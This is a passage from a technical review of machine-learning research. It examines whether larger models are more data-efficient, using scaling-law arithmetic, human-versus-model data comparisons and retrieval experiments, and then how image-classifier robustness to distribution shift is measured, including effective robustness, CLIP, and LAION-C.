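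The evidence is mixed on whether larger models need less data to learn new tasks after pretraining. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models need fewer examples to improve at mathematics, but that this benefit levels off as models grow. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters started out better at mathematics than one with 1 billion, but reinforcement learning improved both by about the same amount. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made reinforcement learning much more effective. Pretraining data may therefore matter more than model size.

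### Patel's argument that scale cannot close the gap

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that larger models will not become as data-efficient as people. His argument has four steps:

1. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood.
2. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 20 trillion to 200 trillion, that is 100,000 to 1 million times as much.
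3. By the scaling law, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss by a factor of only about 10.
4. People must therefore be on a different scaling curve, which current models cannot reach by growing.

The third step addresses the common hope that a model as large as the brain might learn like a person. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, a model would have to be 20 times larger to match the brain.

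The estimate of 200 million tokens is reasonable. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a 20-year-old has received between 30 million words of language, if they grew up hearing little speech and did not read, and about 400 million, if they read a lot. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* cites a higher upper estimate of 1.4 billion tokens in ten years. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has still received about 14,000 times as much.

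The gap is larger for some abilities than for others. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) finds that models learn much of their syntax from under 10 million words, less than many children hear by age three. *Baby Scale* (2026) finds that when training sets are about the size of a child's language input, more data still improves grammar but helps much less with word meaning and knowledge of the world.

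### What infinitely many parameters would save

The third step follows from the scaling law given earlier:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Suppose a developer has divided a compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best way. Raising N by 1 percent lowers the size penalty, A/N^a, by about a percent of itself. Paying for this by cutting D by 1 percent raises the data penalty, B/D^b, by about b percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

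a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large network has no size penalty, so its data penalty can be as large as that whole sum without any change in the loss. If it needs only D' tokens, then:

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same at every scale. The table also shows the saving from finite increases in size.

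| Parameters, relative to the best split | Data saved, published exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 20 times | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Infinitely many | 8.5-fold | 7.0-fold |

A model as large as Patel estimates the brain to be would need about a quarter of the data, which would only reduce the 100,000-fold gap to about 25,000-fold.

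Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, and this is nearly true. Whatever the value of b, the saving stays below e^(1/a), which is 19 for a = 0.34. For a thousandfold saving, a would have to be below 0.145, which is less than half of either estimate of a.

The assumption of a compute-optimal split matters more, because developers often train a smaller network for longer. DeepSeek V4 was trained on 600 tokens per parameter, so it has about 30 times fewer parameters than the compute-optimal split would give it for the same text. Giving such a network infinitely many parameters would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 60 with the corrected exponents, or 100 with the published ones. That reduction is much larger than Patel's, but still about a thousand times too small.

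### Does the formula apply to a brain?

With 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens, a person has 500,000 synapses per token. The networks that Kim and colleagues trained had at most seven parameters per token, so nobody has tested the formula near the human ratio.

It already fails under much milder conditions, because it cannot represent the overfitting that occurs when a large network repeats a small training set. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition that grows faster than the number of repeats. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a different formula:

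L = E + (L0 − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = A/N^a + B/T^b + C × N^g/D^d

Here D is the number of unique examples, T is the number of examples including repeats, and L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term in h is an overfitting penalty that grows with the size of the network. When Bryant and Liu predicted the results of larger runs from smaller ones, their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, and the next best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

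Under this formula, an infinitely large network trained on a fixed amount of data would learn nothing. But the constants apply to only one training recipe, and a developer can change the recipe as the network grows. Kim and colleagues did so by using stronger weight decay. Even then, by their fitted curve, going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would raise the data-efficiency gain only from 2.09 to 2.29. The better formulas and the experiments therefore support Patel's conclusion that increasing a network's size saves little data, although his exact factor is unreliable.

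None of this rules out a training method that makes better use of very large networks. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the blogger Gwern suggests that brains generalise well because they are very large relative to the amount of data they learn from, and because they learn in very large steps. He proposes training networks with trillions of parameters in the same way, but considers the idea unlikely.

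### The same loss or the same abilities?

Patel's formula compares networks that reach the same loss, but people do not reach that loss. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A large model therefore uses some of its training data to learn details that no person could predict, such as the usual wording of a legal notice in dozens of languages.

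The 100,000-fold gap and the 8.5-fold saving are not directly comparable. The gap compares how much data people and models have actually received, while the saving compares how much data is needed to reach the same loss. Combining them would require knowing how much text a model needs to match a person's abilities, whatever its loss. Frank adds that tests of children are usually simple and come with a lot of help, while researchers often give models complex reasoning tasks. A fairer test might shrink the gap, but he expects much of it to remain, because adults can pass most of the tests that researchers give to models.

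### Evolution and the senses

Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, since a network starts with random parameters and a person does not. He cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects. Completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players seemed to learn the original game quickly largely because they already knew what ladders and keys were for.

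Some of this prior knowledge could come from evolution. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network, since it is 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually about 750 megabytes, because it has 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime.

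That reply rules out inherited parameters, but people could still inherit a useful starting point, which might not take much information to store. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* had learned no facts about any human language, yet training on artificial sequences had prepared it to learn six of them from its prompt. If evolution did something similar, that would explain some of human data efficiency. But it would also support Patel's view that people are on a different curve, since a better starting point is not the same as a larger network.

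The other possible source is the senses. Knoche estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier text collection contains. Patel's estimate is far lower, equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even his figure would shrink the gap to a factor of between about 100 and 20,000.

Neither number measures how much of the input is useful. Gwern calls the raw rate meaningless because most of what people see is redundant, like the view of a room during an hour at a computer. He also notes that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed their scaling exponents. Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the sensory data they lack cannot be what makes people intelligent. This is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential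 on its own, but weaker evidence about sensory experience as a whole, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around.

Children also get better at learning as they grow, which a fixed starting point would not explain. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power k. If children learned equally well from each hour of speech at every age, k would be 1, but he estimated values between 10.6 and 13.3.

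If a one-year-old has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying a particular word, the chance at age two would be about 1 in 500 with k = 1 and about 60 percent with k = 10.6. Frank found values of k near 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, so their learning did not speed up.

Frank's data come from parents' reports, so they reflect improvements in speech and memory as well as in learning. The models were also too small to do much in-context learning, the most obvious way for a language model to get better at learning.

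### Learning a new skill

Patel also replies that these explanations cover only the start of learning. A pretrained model should already have its own equivalent of whatever evolution and childhood contribute to a person. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but Patel says developers pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each new skill they teach a model. In reinforcement learning, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task.

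Knoche answers that developers have had little reason to use less data, and that in-context learning is the fairer comparison for a new skill. Self-driving cars, another of Patel's examples, are also limited by their onboard computers. Knoche calculates that a Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, while the brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Tesla must therefore make up for a small network with a very large amount of driving data.

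In-context learning had clear limits when researchers tested it in early 2026. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7 percent of the 1,899 tasks in *CL-bench* (2026), which require new knowledge from the prompt. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models could learn new word meanings from a prompt and still fail to use them reliably. Both results predate the current models, so they are weak evidence of how limited in-context learning is now.

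### What pretraining leaves in the text

Giving a model the same text in pretraining and in its prompt is a direct way to compare pretraining with in-context learning. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five networks of 6.4 billion to 78 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They then used retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The passages came from the same collections used for pretraining, so retrieval should not have helped if the networks had already learned everything useful in those collections.

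Retrieval raised the smallest network's score on the MMLU exam questions from 48.7 to 60.6 percent. The full collections it searched included text it had not seen in training, but it still scored 58.6 percent when the search covered only its own training text. Removing documents that overlapped with the exam questions made little difference.

Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval and used it to convert each score with retrieval into a compute-equivalent gain. The gains averaged 4.86, but some of the original scores lay well off the curve, which distorts the individual gains. The last column of the table gives corrected gains, with both scores read off the curve.

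| Training compute (operations) | MMLU alone (percent) | MMLU with retrieval (percent) | Published gain | Gain with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

The published gains rise and then fall, which might mean that retrieval becomes steadily less useful in larger models. The recalculated gains fall from the start but level off at about 4. Five networks are too few to decide between the two patterns, and the two patterns lead to very different forecasts for a run of 10^26 operations.

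Retrieval did more than supply forgotten facts, since the average gain was larger on science and mathematics questions (6.2) than on the humanities (2.5). Some of the benefit may come from the search program, which used two other, separately trained language models. These figures also don't account for the extra computation needed to search the text and read the passages for every question.

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with networks of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. For the larger networks, retrieving text from the training set gave 72 to 92 percent of the benefit of retrieving unseen text. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the information in the prompt, even when the network had already been trained on it.

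Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small networks, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests most in large ones. Fang and colleagues, whose networks were mostly much larger, found that the improvement in accuracy fell from 11.9 points to 5.5 as compute increased. Perhaps the benefit peaks at intermediate sizes because very small networks cannot make good use of the retrieved passages, while very large ones can already answer more of the questions without them. The two groups used different benchmarks, so this is a guess.

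## What counts as robustness to unfamiliar data: lessons from image models

The methods described so far are mostly meant to lower the loss or raise the score on fairly familiar data. Researchers have studied performance on unfamiliar data most closely in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. That work, mostly from 2020 to 2025, revealed several ways to mistake general progress or broader training data for a better ability to generalise.

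### Distribution shift

An image classifier learns from pairs of an image, x, and its correct label, y. The training pairs come from a probability distribution, P(x, y), which gives the chance of drawing each pair. If the test pairs come from a different distribution, Q(x, y), there is a distribution shift and the test is out-of-distribution (OOD).

In a covariate shift, the images change but the right label for any given image does not, so a pencil drawing of a dog is still labelled "dog". In a label shift, the classes occur in different proportions.

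A distribution shift can occur even when the test data contains no new kind of image. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, give the example of training photographs in which 90 percent of the cats are indoors and 90 percent of the dogs are outdoors. If the test reverses these proportions, a network that has learned to associate sofas with cats will do badly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an in-support shift. If a network has trained only on daytime photographs, a test on photographs taken at night is an out-of-support shift.

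As with text, whether an image is OOD depends on the training set. If a developer adds enough blurred photographs to a training set of sharp ones, a test on blurred photographs becomes in-distribution, and the model's score may rise a lot even though the training method has not changed.

Most of the research starts from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have built many shifted tests for it, including these five:

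| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure closely |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a common network, ResNet-50, had misclassified |

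These are natural shifts, because the images are unmodified. Synthetic shifts alter existing images, for example by adding noise or blur.

### Effective and relative robustness

Suppose one classifier scores 80 percent on ImageNet and 75 percent on a shifted test, while another scores 90 and 76 percent. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the tests, compared with 5 for the first. It may have that one-point lead only because it is a better classifier in general.

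Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this example to argue for two separate measures. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts the shifted accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models from their in-distribution accuracy. For a model f, they then defined:

Effective robustness = OOD accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

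Relative robustness = OOD accuracy with a method − OOD accuracy without it

A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, improved only effective robustness on a test of small changes between video frames. Networks trained this way did better on the shifted frames than ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their relative robustness was negative because they did worse than the same networks without adversarial training. ResNet-50 versions lost 8.5 points of accuracy on average.

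Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that most methods designed to improve robustness did not improve it on natural shifts. Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and unreliable. Three of the best examples had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points, while another network trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

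Special training algorithms do not seem to have done much better since. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that none of the many algorithms for OOD generalisation has substantially improved OOD performance. It instead recommends predicting how existing models will perform on new data, and provides 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD data sets for testing such predictions.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models follow a predictable curve. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that they do so on many distribution shifts. After a suitable transformation of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, the models lie close to a straight line.

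One such transformation is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

An accuracy of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, so its logit is ln 3, or 1.10. The transformation is needed because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a straight line through the raw figures could not continue forever. Miller and colleagues used the probit, a similar function based on the normal distribution.

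Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted a line to the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues had evaluated. Using the average accuracy on the five tests in the table above, they got:

logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.76 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

For a model with 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the right-hand side is 0.76 × 1.10 − 1.49 = −0.66, which corresponds to an accuracy of 34 percent. For a model with 85 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the same calculation gives 46 percent. The table compares two models on the line with a hypothetical third model above the line.

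| Model | ImageNet (percent) | Shifted images (percent) | Expected from the line (percent) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Better, but ordinary | 85 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Robust | 75 | 50 | 34 | 16 |

The better model scores about 12 points higher than the ordinary one on shifted images. A paper could truthfully report that as an improvement in OOD accuracy, but none of it is effective robustness. An ordinary model would need about 88 percent on ImageNet to match the robust model's 50 percent on shifted images.

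The fitted line differs for each shift. For ImageNetV2, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues found a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.49 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021). On that line, a model with 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet would score 63 percent on ImageNetV2, a much smaller drop than the average over the five tests.

Miller and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, to test what moves a model off the line. They varied the model's size and regularisation, stopped training at different points, and trained on random samples of between 1 and 80 percent of the data. All these changes moved models along the line but not off it. Even simple methods that predate deep learning, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, followed the same line.

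This suggests that if a data-efficiency method works like having more data from the same source, it should improve accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images together, without adding effective robustness. This is an inference, because Miller and colleagues did not test the ensembles and strong weight decay described earlier.

### Why the line appears, and where it breaks

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, argue that such different models lie on one line because their predictions are similar. An accurate model usually gets right nearly everything that a less accurate model gets right, plus some harder images. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9 percent of images.

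Suppose three models have accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and each correctly classifies every image the previous one does. The images then fall into four groups: 60 percent that all three models get right, 10 percent that only the better two get right, 10 percent that only the best gets right, and 20 percent that all three get wrong. If a shifted test changes the sizes of these groups only moderately, the models' accuracies on the shifted test, plotted against their original accuracies, stay close to a line.

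A large shift can break the pattern. If the first group shrinks to 50 percent, the second grows to 40 percent and the third disappears, the accuracies become 50, 90 and 90 percent. The middle model is then 20 points above the line between the other two. This explanation therefore requires both similar predictions and a moderate shift.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern. One was Camelyon17, where a network must detect breast cancer in tissue images. The test images come from a hospital outside the training set, with different staining and imaging practices. Models with about 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. For shifts like these, a model's ordinary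 test score is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data, so there is no reliable baseline for measuring effective robustness.

Plotting models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet gives a bent line instead of a straight one. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near zero on ImageNet-A, and above that level scores rise steeply. The bend appears because ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 got wrong. Someone who saw only the scores might think the better models had suddenly gained a new ability.

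### CLIP's large apparent gain

OpenAI's CLIP seemed to break the pattern on almost every natural shift. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption and different for mismatched pairs.

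CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet. It compares a photograph with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75 percent of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts. Crabbé and colleagues report that a large version of CLIP scored 75 percent on ImageNet and 72 percent on the five shifted tests. The line for ordinary models predicts 34 percent on the shifted tests at that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 38 points. An ordinary model would need 96 percent on ImageNet to match CLIP on the shifted tests.

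Much of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet by training a simple classifier on the output of its image network. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. An ordinary model that improved this much on ImageNet would have gained about 11 points on shifted images, according to the line fitted to the five tests. CLIP's accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

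Radford and colleagues suggested that a zero-shot model cannot exploit misleading patterns found only in ImageNet, because it has never trained on ImageNet. But they acknowledged that CLIP's robustness might also come from its large and varied training data or from its use of language.

### How fine-tuning removes robustness

Andreassen and colleagues found the same loss in models trained only on images. They took networks pretrained on large image collections and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, measuring effective robustness after every pass over the data. It rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. Networks trained from random parameters never had significant effective robustness.

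Accuracy on the shifted images kept rising while effective robustness fell. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 75 to 85 percent on ImageNet and from 50 to 52 percent on shifted images. An ordinary model with 75 percent on ImageNet would have 34 percent on shifted images, and one with 85 percent would have 46, so effective robustness has dropped from 16 points to 6. A researcher who stopped training early could report a robustness gain that the finished model would not have.

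The peak was higher for larger networks and for networks pretrained on larger and more varied collections. At their peak, the networks made different mistakes from ordinary models. The best one correctly labelled 10 percent of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation, in which models can leave the line if they find different images difficult than ordinary models do.

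Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the robustness. In one, they mixed the original images back in while fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on its original task then fell from 69 to 63 percent, instead of to 39 percent without the mixing. But it retained no more effective robustness, so reducing forgetting was not enough. Changing the order of easy and hard examples did not work either.

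Models do not always lose all their effective robustness. None remained on ImageNetV2, but some did on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Crabbé and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, the large CLIP model scored 85 percent on ImageNet and 67 percent on the five shifted tests, which left it with about 21 of its original 38 points of effective robustness.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between tests. They evaluated 55 pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. None had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, not even a billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the same models had substantial effective robustness on sketches.

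Their theory starts from a simple classifier fine-tuned on images that vary in only some of the possible ways. Fine-tuning fully determines how the classifier responds to those kinds of variation, whatever its starting parameters. Pretraining still affects how it responds to variation that the fine-tuning images lack. Pretraining should therefore help with sketches or night-time photographs if the fine-tuning images include none, but not with a misleading link between cats and sofas in those images.

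Experiments with altered ImageNet images supported this. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted the training images so that colour predicted the class, then broke this link in the test images, pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness. Pretraining helped considerably when the test images were upside down or had a tint that the networks had not seen in fine-tuning. More pretraining may therefore never fix a bias in the fine-tuning data. Correcting that data can fix the bias, and a small corrected set may be enough. In a hair-colour recognition task, fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced examples gave a more robust network than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, a large dataset of faces.

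Robustness also depends on how a model is adapted. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven methods and reports an average OOD robustness of 73 percent for updating the whole network and 61 percent for training a new final layer. Radford and colleagues trained only a final classifier, so their result may not apply to other ways of adapting CLIP.

### Did language make CLIP robust?

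In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training loss. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that training on more images from the same source moves a model along the line.

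To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then trained one set of models on the photographs with this text, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

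Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. They trained a network on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr images with captions. The network learned first from the images alone, then from class labels assigned by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8 percent on shifted images, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 percent of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Neither changing the test phrases nor training on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's gave any real gain in robustness. They concluded that the varied training images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

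Crabbé and colleagues' results for one type of network, ResNet-50, show the same pattern. The last two columns of this table come from applying their line to the accuracies they report.

| Training data | ImageNet (percent) | Shifted images (percent) | Expected from the line (percent) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with class labels | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ImageNet with Flickr text | 28 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
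| YFCC-15M with captions | 32 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| CC-12M with captions | 36 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60 | 44 | 23 | 21 |

CC-12M is another collection of web images, with 12 million pairs. It is smaller than YFCC-15M but gave twice as much effective robustness, so the source of the images matters as well as their number.

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, dispute the idea that little else matters. They compared CLIP's training loss with an ordinary classification loss, using captions to assign the class labels. The ordinary loss sometimes gave more robust models on CC-12M and another web collection, LAION, but always gave less robust ones on YFCC. A conclusion about training losses drawn from one collection may therefore be wrong for another.

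The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ordinary training set leaves out images whose captions contain no class name. This selection has a large effect by itself. With CLIP's loss and about 2 million YFCC images, a random sample gave 5.4 percent on shifted images, while images selected with Feuer and colleagues' list of class names gave 10.8 percent. Some of the disagreement may therefore still be due to which images the networks trained on.

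Feuer and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a linear trend from weak models to strong ones when the loss or the labelling differs. Many controlled comparisons, including most rows in the table, involve models with less than 40 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

### The gain disappears with a second in-distribution test

All these results treat ImageNet as the in-distribution test, but CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of in-distribution test can determine which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when held-out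 YFCC images were used instead.

This happens because a model usually does worse on an in-distribution test that does not match its training data. The line therefore predicts low accuracy on the shifted data, which the model can easily exceed.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two in-distribution tests, one for each training set:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w1 × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w2 × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

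The constants w1, w2 and b are fitted to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two collections. The models now lie near a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy is above that plane.

| Models and comparison | Average effective robustness, ImageNet test only (points) | Average effective robustness, both tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC models, compared with ImageNet models | 2.59 | 0.77 |
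| LAION models, compared with ImageNet models | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also predicted accuracy much better. In the comparison with LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two tests together explained 98 percent. For larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues left out of the fit, using both tests reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

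CLIP is still far better at recognising sketches than an ordinary ImageNet model, which is useful to anyone who needs to classify them. But this advantage is no longer evidence that CLIP generalises better from the data it has seen. A developer who used CLIP's method on a narrow collection of data should not expect the same robustness.

This method has limits too. It requires knowing what each model was trained on, which outsiders can't know when a company keeps its training data private. It also assumes that the two in-distribution tests are fairly similar to each other compared with the shifted tests. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tests such as ImageNet-R may no longer be OOD for a model trained on much of the web.

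### LAION-C and the search for unfamiliar images

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness to damaged images. It adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. Networks trained only on ImageNet had not learned from such images, but networks trained on web data probably have, because many photographs on the web are blurred or badly compressed. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a network has seen similar damage in training.

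Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a replacement, *LAION-C*, with six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in a very large web collection. They applied each distortion at five intensities to photographs in 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, producing more than 130,000 images. They then tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

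They also tested 19 people in a laboratory and collected 11,400 answers. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table compares the best person with the best model and gives the accuracy of one large network before and after fine-tuning on the distortions.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model against best person | Before fine-tuning (percent) | After fine-tuning (percent) |
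|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | Similar | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Rebuilds the image from bent vertical lines | Similar, but people win at the highest intensity | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its colours | Similar | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | Model far ahead | 88.2 | 97.8 |
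| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | Model far ahead | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other pictures | Model far ahead | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The high scores after fine-tuning show that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object. They also show that the test would quickly lose its value if developers trained on it.

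Li and colleagues give several reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is. They easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's in the LAION collection. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40. They also note that models perform worse on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be difficult without being unfamiliar.

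A few years earlier, people had done far better than networks on distorted images, so the best models' results are a real advance. Training on the same kinds of damage might explain results on ImageNet-C, but it does not explain these. However, the comparison takes the best of many models separately for each condition, and most models still did worse than people on the mosaic and glitched images. The network in the table got 99.8 percent on undistorted photographs but averaged 57 percent across the six distortions before fine-tuning. A network can therefore match people on distorted images and still be much less accurate on them than on undistorted ones.

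The models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between the models' errors and people's, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means exactly the same errors, and got values between 0 and 0.4. They suspect that the models partly rely on the background. This could cause the models to fail where the background is misleading, even if people would have no trouble.

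More recent models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar natural images. *OODBench* (2026) tested ten leading vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on scenes from the driving data set nuScenes. All ten did significantly worse on the hard out-of-distribution images than on the in-distribution images. The benchmark uses a scoring model to separate the two groups, so some of the drop may come from choosing images that are difficult for models, as with ImageNet-A.

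## Language models on text and tasks unlike their training data

When image classifiers trained on the same data are plotted by their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, they tend to fall on one line, so the first accuracy predicts the second. Language models show a similar relationship between their losses on familiar and unfamiliar text. Their performance on tasks is harder to predict, because a task can be unfamiliar in its wording, numbers, length or the way it combines known steps.

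### From familiar loss to unfamiliar loss

Excess loss is the part of a model's loss that lies above the loss floor. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) relates a model's excess loss on one collection of text to its excess loss on another:

L_out − E_out = K × (L_in − E_in)^k

L_in and L_out are the model's losses on in-distribution and OOD text. E_in and E_out are the minimum losses that models trained on the same collection approach on each kind of text as parameters and data grow without limit. K and k are fitted constants.

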